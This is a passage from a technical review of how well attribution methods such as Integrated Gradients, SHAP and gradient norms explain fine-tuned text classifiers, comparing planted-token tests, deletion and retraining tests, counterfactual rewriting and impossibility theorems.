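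$$P@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap S(x)|}{k}$$

Mean rank is the average position of the lowest-ranked planted token, so it measures how far down the list a reader must go to find all the planted tokens. If a heatmap ranks #0 first, a comma second and #1 ninth, the precision for that text is 0.5 and the rank is 9. A perfect method has a precision of 1 and a mean rank of 1 or 2, depending on whether the shortcut has one token or two.

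The table gives the lowest and highest results on BERT across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Integrated Gradients explains the logit here.

| Method | Precision at k | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 1–2 |
| LIME, unknown token, 3,000 samples | 0.59–1.00 | 1–97 |
| Integrated Gradients, [MASK] reference | 0.47–0.99 | 1–110 |
| Integrated Gradients, [PAD] reference | 0.14–0.79 | 3–243 |
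| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.29–0.59 | 16–213 |
| Gradient, mean of its numbers | 0.38–0.45 | 12–206 |

For single-token shortcuts in full reviews, Integrated Gradients with a [MASK] reference found the planted token almost every time, with a precision of 0.99. For two-token shortcuts in the same reviews, precision fell to about 0.6 and the mean rank rose to between 82 and 110. Typically, one planted token ranked near the top and the other far down the ranking.

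The zero reference probably does badly because of layer normalization. The other two references kept [CLS] and [SEP] in place, so those tokens necessarily scored zero. The tokens that outranked the planted ones must therefore have been almost entirely words and punctuation. With the [MASK] reference, in short sentences with a single planted token, another token outranked the planted one 29% of the time. Excluding special tokens from the scores therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining highlights are right.

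Small changes to how a method was set up had large effects on its results. For single tokens in the Wikipedia comments, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the precision of Integrated Gradients with [MASK] from 0.69 to 0.27. LIME did better in almost every case when it replaced words with the unknown token instead of [MASK]. On token-in-context shortcuts in short sentences, its precision was 0.88 with the unknown token and 0.62 with [MASK]. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifier was exposed to unknown tokens during fine-tuning but not to [MASK].

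The tests didn't include SHAP. The LIME result is still a reason for caution about SHAP, because SHAP's default masker also uses [MASK] for BERT. All the figures come from one training run per classifier, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

### Why an unsigned score can win

The method that performed best is also the simplest. It scores each token by the length of the gradient at that token's embedding, with no reference input, path or masking.

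The test suits gradient length in one respect, because it checks which tokens matter regardless of which label they support. Gradient length is large whenever a small change to a token's embedding can move the output in either direction. A signed score ranks a token lower if the products it sums cancel out, which layer normalization encourages in BERT, or if the token counts against the label.

However, the score doesn't show which label a token supports, and it doesn't satisfy completeness. Like any plain gradient, it can also miss a token whose effect has levelled off.

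The result also depends on the network. On an LSTM, the same gradient norm had a precision of about 0.5 on all six two-token tests, while Gradient × Input, which did poorly on BERT, found the single token every time. But on full reviews, the precision of Gradient × Input fell from 1.00 for a single token to 0.35 for the harder shortcut of a token in context. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, make its gradients less noisy. Llama also has residual connections, but that alone doesn't show that the gradient norm would perform best on it.

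### When the text also gives the answer

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, got far worse results on BERT with a shortcut that looks simpler. They took 30% of the training sentences, which came from film reviews, and added "dragon" to the positive ones and "lizard" to the negative ones. The gradient ranked the planted word first in only 12.1% of cases, and Integrated Gradients did so in 13.5%.

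Bastings and colleagues blame the fact that these scores were calculated by averaging the numbers for each token. That can't be the whole explanation, because their averaged gradient found the single planted token in 41% of short sentences.

The studies also differ in how they handled labels, which may matter more. Pezeshkpour and colleagues left the labels unchanged, so "superb" and "dragon" indicate the same label. A classifier can then get many sentences right without relying much on "dragon", and a heatmap that ranks "superb" highest may be correct. The low figures could reflect poor explanations, a classifier that used the planted word less than expected, or both.

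Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, remove this ambiguity by reassigning the labels before planting the cue. In a two-class dataset, each text keeps its label with probability *r* and otherwise gets the opposite one. A classifier that ignores the cue then has an expected accuracy of at most

$$\max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With *r* = 0.5, a classifier that ignores the cue can do no better than chance, so one with 95% accuracy must be relying on it. The synthetic examples in the Bastings protocol work the same way.

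In one experiment, researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A small LSTM-based network reached over 97% accuracy. A classifier can therefore rely on articles alone, and a heatmap that highlighted only them would be correct. The study's text experiments tested attention weights and models that select their own evidence, but not SHAP or Integrated Gradients. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so the attention weights gave almost no hint that the network relied on them.

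### SHAP and the word "honestly"

The most direct evidence on SHAP comes from Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*. They removed the word "honestly" from a set of Yelp reviews, then put it back into 0% of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star, 50% of the three-star, 75% of the four-star and 100% of the five-star reviews. BERT was 63% accurate on test reviews with the same pattern and 36% accurate when the pattern was reversed, so it relied on the word.

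They then averaged the SHAP scores over 100 test reviews containing shortcuts:

| Training data | Tokens | Score for one star | Score for five stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pattern | "honestly" | −0.851 | 1.579 |
| Full pattern | Other tokens | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| "honestly" 20% less frequent | "honestly" | −0.231 | 0.533 |
| "honestly" 20% less frequent | Other tokens | 0.003 | −0.012 |

SHAP gives the planted word the right sign for both labels, and its scores shrink when the correlation in the training data is weaker. This is good evidence that SHAP responds to a cue the classifier uses. But the averages don't show how often "honestly" would be the highest-scoring word in a heatmap. The average for the other tokens is close to zero partly because positive and negative scores cancel, so individual words in a review may still score higher than "honestly". Precision at *k* would measure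 this, but the study doesn't report it.

The size of the scores is also a poor guide to how much the classifier relies on a cue. In another version, reviews opened with "I wrote this review in" followed by a country, mostly for high ratings, or a city, mostly for low ones. Reversing this pattern lowered BERT's accuracy by 27 percentage points, as much as reversing the pattern for "honestly". Yet the average five-star scores were only 0.193 for country names and −0.111 for city names. One possible reason is that the tokenizer splits many place names into several tokens, which divides the score among them.

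The researchers also fine-tuned three Llama models and found that these models used the shortcuts too. They calculated SHAP scores only for BERT and for a variant with a retrained final layer, so the SHAP results don't cover decoder models such as Llama.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The researchers in these experiments knew which token to look for, but an auditor usually doesn't. Most of the evidence on cases where the shortcut is unknown comes from studies of images.

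Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. They scored each heatmap's similarity to an ideal one that highlights only the planted cue, with 1 meaning identical. For dog photographs with a tag, Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.77 when it didn't. For X-rays used to estimate bone age, the scores were 0.67 and 0.46. At least for the photographs, a highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the classifier used it.

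They also compared heatmaps from affected and clean classifiers on images without the cue, which is what an unsuspecting auditor would see. They concluded that the auditor couldn't detect the problem from the heatmaps. The Integrated Gradients heatmaps did differ between the classifiers, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their rule of thumb. But an auditor with only one classifier couldn't make this comparison.

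Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether such differences contain useful information. For each cue, they trained 100 affected and 100 clean classifiers, then trained another network to tell from a heatmap which group a classifier belonged to. On simple pictures of shapes, this network was right 72–83% of the time for classifiers it hadn't seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. Cardozo and colleagues argue that the heatmaps contain useful information but people often can't see it. However, their network learned from many examples of classifiers with that exact cue, which someone looking for an unknown cue wouldn't have.

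People did poorly in both user studies. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. With heatmaps from SmoothGrad, a gradient method, participants who knew about possible planted cues gave both the clean and the affected classifier a median rating of 3. Those who didn't know gave them median ratings of 4 and 3, which isn't a clear rejection of the affected one. Participants didn't see explanations from SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

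Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a smaller test on text with nine graduate students. They planted neutral adjectives, first names or pronouns in film reviews and told the students to look for words associated with a sentiment, without saying which words. The students saw ten misclassified reviews for each method and could test their own texts on the classifier. They identified the planted words 31.6% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 47.0% of the time with a method that highlights words in the most influential training reviews. Nine people are too few to rank the methods, but the students had an easier task than an auditor would, because they knew there was a shortcut to find.

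### Are planted tokens too easy to find?

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) criticizes earlier studies for planting only extreme shortcuts. The artificial tokens in the Bastings protocol have no other meaning and predict the label perfectly, whereas a natural shortcut may be an ordinary word that predicts the label correctly 80% of the time. A method that finds an artificial token such as #0 could still miss such a word.

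Eshuijs and colleagues tested subtler cues in a decoder, GPT-2, which they fine-tuned to classify short extracts from film reviews. They inserted one actor's name into positive extracts and another's into negative ones, in about 0.3% of the training data. Adding the "positive" actor's name to negative extracts lowered accuracy on them from 70% to 33%. In further tests, a name still had an effect when it appeared under the "wrong" label 20% of the time. A few attention heads in the last layers detected the name and shifted the output towards its label. The researchers built an attribution method that traces the output of these heads back to the tokens. A cue can evidently be rare, imperfect and natural-looking and still strongly affect a decoder's output, but these results don't show how well SHAP or Integrated Gradients would find it.

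In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested attribution methods on ordinary words. They wrote female, male and non-binary versions of the same sentences, which differ only in words like "she" and "her", and trained BERT to tell them apart. Integrated Gradients put a larger share of its total credit on the gendered words than any other method tested, including plain gradients. LIME and GradientSHAP came next. But when only the words for the sentence's subject changed, most methods gave those words less than a quarter of the credit.

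A method can rank the right token first and still give it a low share of the total. If "she" gets 0.24 and each of 19 other words gets 0.04, "she" is far ahead of the rest with less than a quarter of the total. This may help explain why plain gradients did worse here than in the Bastings tests. An unsigned score is above zero for almost every token, which lowers the share of the right ones even if they rank first.

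Natural cues aren't always harder to find than planted ones. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took 100 film reviews that contain a numerical rating and replaced each rating with the opposite extreme. This flipped 38% of the predictions, confirming that their classifier used the rating. Integrated Gradients put a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens in 78% of the reviews. It had ranked "dragon" or "lizard" first in only 13.5% of cases, although ranking first is a stricter test than ranking in the top five.

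In the second example, the highest-scoring tokens in tweets that a hate-speech classifier got wrong included some that look uninformative: the full stop, the colon, "@" and "the". This ranking excluded known hate words. Replacing "the" with [MASK] flipped 12.7% of the predictions on tweets containing it, and replacing the colon flipped 11.1%. Masking a random token flipped only 1.8%, so the classifier did use at least some of these uninformative-looking tokens.

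An easy test is still useful for ruling methods out. If a configuration misses #0 in most texts, even though nothing else decides the label, it has failed under favourable conditions. Passing is much weaker evidence. Differences between studies also make it risky to choose a method based on someone else's results.

In the 2021 study, Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a "dry run" on models that are certain to use a known cue before analysing the real model. To test whether a method can detect reliance on final punctuation, a developer could add film reviews with random labels to the training data, ending those labelled positive with a full stop and those labelled negative with a semicolon. Both groups need a mark because a missing full stop would leave nothing to highlight. The developer would fine-tune the same model on this data and check that it is nearly 100% accurate on new reviews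 of this kind, while the original classifier scores about 50%. Precision at 1, calculated with the settings intended for the real heatmaps, then measures how often the method ranks the decisive mark first. If it rarely does, the absence of punctuation from the real heatmaps is no evidence that the classifier ignores it.

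## Tests that delete or replace the highlighted tokens

A deletion test can check a heatmap from a classifier that is already in use, which planted cues can't do because they require special training data. The test removes the tokens with the highest attribution scores, runs the classifier again and measures how much the output changes. If the scores are faithful, the output should change a lot.

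### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard measures use the probability *p* of the label that the classifier predicted for the full text *x*. With *R* for the highlighted tokens,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R \text{ alone})$$

High comprehensiveness means that the classifier's prediction depended on the highlighted tokens. Low sufficiency means that those tokens alone were nearly enough to produce the same prediction, so a lower score is better, despite the name.

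Suppose a classifier gives "Great cast, dull film." a probability of 0.88 of being negative, and two heatmaps highlight different words (the numbers are invented):

| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| "cast" | 0.91 | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The first heatmap does better on both measures. But the measures can disagree when words are redundant. In "a dull, boring film", a correct highlight on "dull" scores poorly on comprehensiveness but well on sufficiency.

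The results depend on how many tokens count as highlighted, so studies usually average over several cut-offs. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Its classifiers, fine-tuned from multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa, judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On English sentence pairs, explaining the predicted label gave these averages:

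| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.316 | 0.264 |
| Gradient × Input, L2 norm | 0.315 | 0.248 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 norm | 0.310 | 0.267 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.291 | 0.279 |

All 13 configurations in the study had a comprehensiveness between 0.278 and 0.316. Explaining the loss instead of the predicted label raised the score for Shapley values from 0.291 to 0.311, which put them in second place, just behind Integrated Gradients with the L2 norm. Changing a setting therefore affected the score about as much as changing the method.

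### Deletion and insertion in a dementia detector

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, tested Integrated Gradients on three fine-tuned BERT models that detect dementia from speech transcripts. The test set had 48 descriptions of the same picture, half of them by people with dementia. The first model predicts the label from [CLS], as usual. The second does the same with a prompt wrapped around the transcript. The third predicts the last word of "Patient has diagnosis [MASK]" and was the most accurate, at 83% compared with 81% for the other two.

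For deletion, they masked the tokens with the highest positive scores and measured the fall in the probability of dementia. For insertion, they restored masked tokens and measured the rise. Faithful scores should give positive numbers in both tests. These are averages over five training runs:

| Readout position | Deletion, top 5% | Deletion, top 50% | Insertion, top 5% | Insertion, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
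| [CLS] | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| [CLS], with prompt | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.123 |
| [MASK] | 0.008 | −0.032 | −0.019 | −0.092 |

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde conclude that the most accurate model has the least faithful token scores. The prompt alone can't be the reason, since the second model has the same prompt.

The evidence for the two [CLS] models is weaker than it looks. The drop of 0.026 has a standard deviation of 0.029 across training runs. The insertion figures are also hard to interpret. According to the study's formulas, the insertion test masks the selected tokens and then restores them, which gives back the original text. The rise should equal the fall in the deletion test, but the table has 0.122 and 0.007, so the actual procedure must have differed from the description.

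A second ranking ordered tokens by the size of their scores, regardless of sign. Masking the top half of the tokens in this ranking raised the usual model's predicted probability of dementia by 0.33. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde infer that many of these tokens counted against dementia. But a heavily masked transcript may resemble disordered speech to the classifier, whichever tokens are missing. The study did not include a control that masked random tokens, which would help separate these explanations.

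The study didn't run deletion tests on SHAP, but it applied SHAP's Partition explainer to one training run of the [MASK] model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave the same average sign to only 11 of 20 prominent tokens. SHAP gave "dry" a positive average score and "drying" a negative one. The explainer stopped at its default limit of 500 model runs, so credit not yet divided among the tokens in a group may explain some of the disagreement.

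### When deletion confuses the classifier

The dementia result illustrates the main objection to deletion tests. A text with tokens deleted is an off-distribution input, as are many of the coalitions that SHAP evaluates. If the output changes, the deleted tokens may have been evidence for the label, or the classifier may be responding unpredictably to a kind of text it was not trained on.

Comprehensiveness measures the drop in the probability of whichever label the classifier predicted, so it can't show whether a token favours a particular label. This matters especially for special tokens. Suppose that deleting [SEP] lowers the probability of the predicted label from 0.88 to 0.60 on a negative review and from 0.90 to 0.58 on a positive one. The comprehensiveness is 0.28 and 0.32, so a heatmap that highlights [SEP] passes the test on both reviews, although [SEP] favours neither label.

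In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) show how arbitrary a classifier's outputs can become when words are masked. They masked words in order of their Integrated Gradients scores, stopping if the predicted label changed. A sentiment classifier gave "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. With "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" masked, the probability fell to 71.7%. Masking more words raised it again, and it was 94.8% with only "words" left. Because the label never changed, the explanation got the worst possible score, although it had ranked the most influential words first.

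Their measure, fidelity, is 100% minus the average share of tokens they had to mask to change the label. On Wikipedia comments, it gave very different results for two toxicity filters of nearly equal quality:

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Fidelity | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Comments whose label never changed | 9% | 86% |

About 91% of the comments in this dataset are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa's stable labels are therefore arguably correct, but they lower its fidelity.

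Crothers and colleagues liken iterative masking to an adversarial attack, a small edit that changes the prediction but not the true label. In one news story about a recall vote in Venezuela, an attack replaced "vote" with "election", and BERT changed its label from world news to business. Masking "vote" had the same effect. A model that resists such edits will score badly on fidelity, so Crothers and colleagues advise against using fidelity scores to compare the interpretability of different models.

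They still consider the measures meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model. This is only partly true for special tokens, because a method that highlights the tokens whose deletion or replacement disrupts the network most can score higher than one that highlights the evidence.

### Masking in proportion to the score

One way to address the objection is to damage tokens instead of removing them. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) randomly set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero. For soft comprehensiveness, the chance of zeroing each number equals the token's attribution score, scaled from 0 to 1, so a token with a score of 0.75 loses about 576 of its 768 numbers. For soft sufficiency, the score is the chance of keeping each number, so the same token keeps about 576. This method also uses the sizes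 of the scores, whereas ordinary deletion uses the scores only to choose the top tokens.

To compare the measures, they counted how often each one rated a method's scores above random scores for the same text. The averages cover four datasets and classifiers based on BERT, SciBERT and RoBERTa:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
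| Attention | 0.404 | 0.525 | 0.400 | 0.479 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.405 | 0.514 | 0.383 | 0.480 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.358 | 0.526 | 0.300 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.428 | 0.516 | 0.368 | 0.467 |
| DeepLift | 0.372 | 0.561 | 0.294 | 0.441 |

Integrated Gradients ranks first under ordinary comprehensiveness but second to last under the soft version, where DeepLift ranks first. DeepLift compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Zhao and Aletras prefer the soft measures because real methods beat random scores more often on them. This reasoning assumes that the methods are better than random, which is what a faithfulness test is supposed to check. Even the soft measures stay close to 0.5, the value expected by chance, although ties may lower the figures. The comparison didn't include SHAP.

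*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that the sufficiency test favors methods that give high scores to many tokens. These methods keep more of the text, which helps them whether or not the scores are right. With Llama on film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. The random scores did better on soft sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089.

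Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, three tokens with scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 have a mean score of 0.42. For a target mean of 0.6, α is 0.5 and the scores become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The tokens' ranking is unchanged, but every method keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

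Huang and Chan applied the test to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which they prompted to classify film reviews from two datasets, without fine-tuning. Integrated Gradients beat random scores on sufficiency in all four combinations of model and dataset, but on comprehensiveness in only one. They ran it with just 16 steps, so numerical error may have contributed to the poor comprehensiveness results. No method was consistently best on sufficiency. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but they chose how many layers it combines for each model and dataset using the same measures they reported.

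The inputs are still unnatural when the test controls the amount of text. This version randomly sets whole embeddings to zero and measures the change in the probabilities of all possible next words. The score can therefore be as high when the unnatural input disrupts the model as when the model loses evidence it was using.

A useful variant of the test for attention sinks keeps the attention weights from the original text fixed while the embeddings change. In the earlier example, removing the sink raised the output from 0.3 to 3.0, but with the weights fixed, the output would stay at 0.3. If a token affects the output only when the weights can change, it does so by redirecting attention rather than by supplying content.

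### Retraining after every deletion

Retraining the classifier on masked texts makes its training data resemble the texts it is tested on. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) extends ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a method from image research. The recursive version masks the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores in every text, trains a new classifier on the result, recalculates the scores and masks the next 10%. In "a dull, boring film", the first round might mask "dull". The new classifier then has to rely on "boring", so a faithful method will highlight that word next. Without the recalculation, "boring" could stay unmasked and keep accuracy high, which would make a faithful method look useless.

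The result is a curve of accuracy or F1 against the share of masked tokens. The final score compares it with the curve for random masking:

$$\frac{\text{area between the random curve and the method's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and performance with everything masked}}$$

A score of 100% means that performance collapses at once, and 0% means that the method does no better than random masking. For fine-tuned RoBERTa, the scores include:

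| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | Gradient, L2 norm | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 33% | 26% | 19% |
| Full film reviews | 35% | 25% | 17% |
| Sentence pairs | 57% | 51% | 41% |
| Artificial reading task, easiest version | 48% | 64% | 52% |
| Artificial reading task, hardest version | −28% | 34% | 22% |

Integrated Gradients is best on the three natural datasets in the table and worst on the artificial task. Its lead over Gradient × Input on film reviews fits the earlier argument about layer normalization, because the position vectors stay in place when the scores here are computed.

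Retraining can also leak the label. If the method masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" must be positive, and the new classifier can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. Leakage may have contributed to the −28%.

In principle, retraining could also test whether separators are informative. A classifier trained on single texts without [SEP] would learn to classify them without it, so its accuracy should fall only if [SEP] had carried information about the label that other tokens don't. But Madsen and colleagues left the start and end tokens out of their rankings. They also left out SHAP, because calculating it for every text in every round would take too long. Since every round produces a new classifier, the test evaluates a method on a type of model and task, and can't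 validate a heatmap from the particular classifier that a moderator uses.

### Rewriting the highlighted words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replace the highlighted tokens with ordinary words and leave the classifier unchanged. They trained a second language model, the editor, to complete masked texts so that they fit a given label. The test masks the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores, and the editor fills them in to fit the opposite label, or the second most likely label if there are more than two. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, the test masks another 10%, up to 50% in total. A more faithful attribution method should need less masking to change the prediction.

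The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked in 200 texts per dataset, using the smallest of three editors. The classifier is Gemma-2b, a decoder, fine-tuned on each dataset.

| Method | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 |
| Removing one token at a time | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Gradient × Input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
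| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

Neither SHAP nor Integrated Gradients is clearly better than choosing tokens at random. Integrated Gradients used only five steps and an all-zero reference, which is a likely cause of its poor result, so the result is evidence only against this configuration.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also measured how unusual the altered texts were for the classifier. They counted a text as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For an instruction-following version of Gemma that was not fine-tuned on the task, replacing the top gradient tokens with a mask marker put 95% of texts over this limit, while the three editors put only 1% to 8% over it. For the fine-tuned version, hardly any texts went over the limit, whatever replaced the tokens.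 Simple deletion and the editors also produced similar rankings of the attribution methods on that model.

This suggests that the off-distribution objection may be less serious for fine-tuned classifiers. But fine-tuning also weakens a model's general knowledge of language, so the model may have become worse at detecting unusual text. Crothers and colleagues instead measured the internal vectors of fine-tuned classifiers, and found that masking two words in a short sentence moved its vectors far from those of normal sentences.

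The editor, like any language model that chooses replacements, may also put the same token back, so a heatmap that correctly highlights a final full stop can fail this test.

### No agreed winner

On film-review sentences, Integrated Gradients ranks first under recursive ROAR but does no better than random on the rewriting test. The difference between the tests may not explain this disagreement, because the two studies also used different models and one ran Integrated Gradients with ten times as many steps.

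Tests can disagree even when they use the same classifiers. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* adds a test that uses translation instead of deletion. The classifier receives an English sentence pair and its translation, and the test measures the rank correlation between the scores of matching words. Gradient × Input with the L2 norm has the highest correlation, 0.72. Integrated Gradients reaches 0.61 with the L2 norm but only 0.19 with the mean, although the two versions differed by less than 0.01 in comprehensiveness. The sampled Shapley values rank eighth of 13 on this test, but ranked second on comprehensiveness when the methods explained the loss. Translation has an advantage over deletion because it produces natural inputs. But consistency doesn't establish faithfulness, since a method that always highlighted the longest word would often agree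 across languages without using the classifier.

There is too little evidence to rank SHAP against Integrated Gradients. Only two of the studies here evaluate Shapley-based methods on fine-tuned classifiers, and both use sampling estimates instead of the Partition explainer, the SHAP library's default for text.

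## What attributions let a person predict about a classifier

A moderator who sees that "dull" scored 0.7 towards the negative label will probably expect that replacing it with a milder word would lower the classifier's confidence in that label. The calculation didn't use the edited text, so even exact scores from Integrated Gradients or SHAP don't guarantee that this prediction is right.

### Why a score can be no better than a guess

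*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats such predictions as a choice between two hypotheses. A user picks one feature of one input and a range around its current value, then asks which of two behaviours the model shows within that range, such as whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. The user's only information about the model is the attribution scores.

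Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when that one is true. Both refer to the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, while always giving the same answer gives 1 and 0. For any complete and linear attribution method, no way of reading the scores can beat such guesses:

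$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. "Linear" here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

The theorem requires that the feature vary continuously around its current value and that the reference input have some chance of lying outside the range in question. The possible models must also include ones that follow either behaviour inside the range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough for this.

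A model with one input is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the reference be 0 and the actual input 1, so that completeness fixes the score at *f*(1) − *f*(0). Here are three models, with straight lines between the listed points:

| Model near 1 | *f*(0) | *f*(0.5) | *f*(1) | *f*(1.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

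All three get a score of 1, so the user can't predict from the score what a slightly higher input would do. Conversely, raising *f*(0) in the first model from 0 to 3 changes the score from 1 to −2, although the model behaves exactly as before near the actual input. Adding more features doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the output may still depend on only one of them, and the others would then all score zero.

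*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives an example in which a Shapley value can suggest the wrong change to an input. The model is $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, and *x* is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with *x* = 1 gets an output of 2, compared with an average of 0, so the Shapley value is +2. That person might conclude that increasing *x* would raise the output further, but any change from 1 lowers it.

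A person also can't conclude from a score of zero that a token has no effect on the label. Replacing a full stop that scores zero with an exclamation mark might still change the label. In a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which Bilodeau and colleagues discuss, Liu and colleagues made the same unsupported inference when they took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on their measure of survival.

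The natural way to change a text is to swap one word for another. In a one-word review, "dull", the attribution score compares "dull" with a reference such as [MASK] and does not limit the classifier's output for "tedious" or "superb". The theorem covers continuous inputs, such as the embeddings in Integrated Gradients, but Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof also works for discrete features with more than a few possible values. A word chosen from a vocabulary of some 30,000 entries should qualify, but SHAP's features have only two values, present and masked.

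### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training doesn't select for it. In the planted-cue tests by Bastings and colleagues, Integrated Gradients with a [MASK] reference found a single decisive token in almost every full review. Scores can therefore be informative about real classifiers, but completeness and linearity don't show that they are, so the user needs evidence from outside the scores.

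Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a result for less extreme cases. For models of the form $ax^n - x$, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the score disagrees with the true slope at least a quarter of the time under certain conditions. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the image datasets.

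None of these datasets contained text, and a single pixel is a poor analogue of a word. The experiments also ran Integrated Gradients with only 20 steps. They therefore support the theorem's practical relevance but do not show how often a heatmap of a film review would mislead a reader.

Some questions remain answerable. In a linear model, the scores give the right answer. For a small enough change, the gradient reliably separates a sensitive output from an insensitive one, which Integrated Gradients and SHAP can't guarantee. For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs. If the output's steepness never exceeds *L*, then *n* random trials within a range δ will detect an effect of size ε with a sensitivity of

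$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and with no false alarms. With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give 92%. The cost rises steeply if several features change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 trials for ten features.

The effect of changing a single token is easy to test directly on a text classifier. One run shows whether replacing "dull" with "slow" changes the label, and about 30,000 runs cover every vocabulary entry in that position. A heatmap can still suggest which position to try first.

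### Three classifiers with the same heatmap

Even a user who only wants to know the effect of deleting a token can't always read it from the scores. Suppose that the output depends on "dull" and the final full stop, and that it is 0 with both masked and 2 with both present. Three classifiers could behave as follows:

| Classifier | "dull" alone | Full stop alone | Both | SHAP scores | Drop after deleting one token |
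|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two effects | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Needs both tokens | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Needs either token | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

The heatmaps are identical, but deleting the full stop lowers the output by 1, by 2 or not at all. Integrated Gradients has the same problem. For two inputs that go from 0 to 1, the functions $x_1 + x_2$, $2x_1x_2$ and $2(x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)$ match the three rows. Each function is symmetric and rises from 0 to 2, so the method attributes 1 to each input in all three cases.

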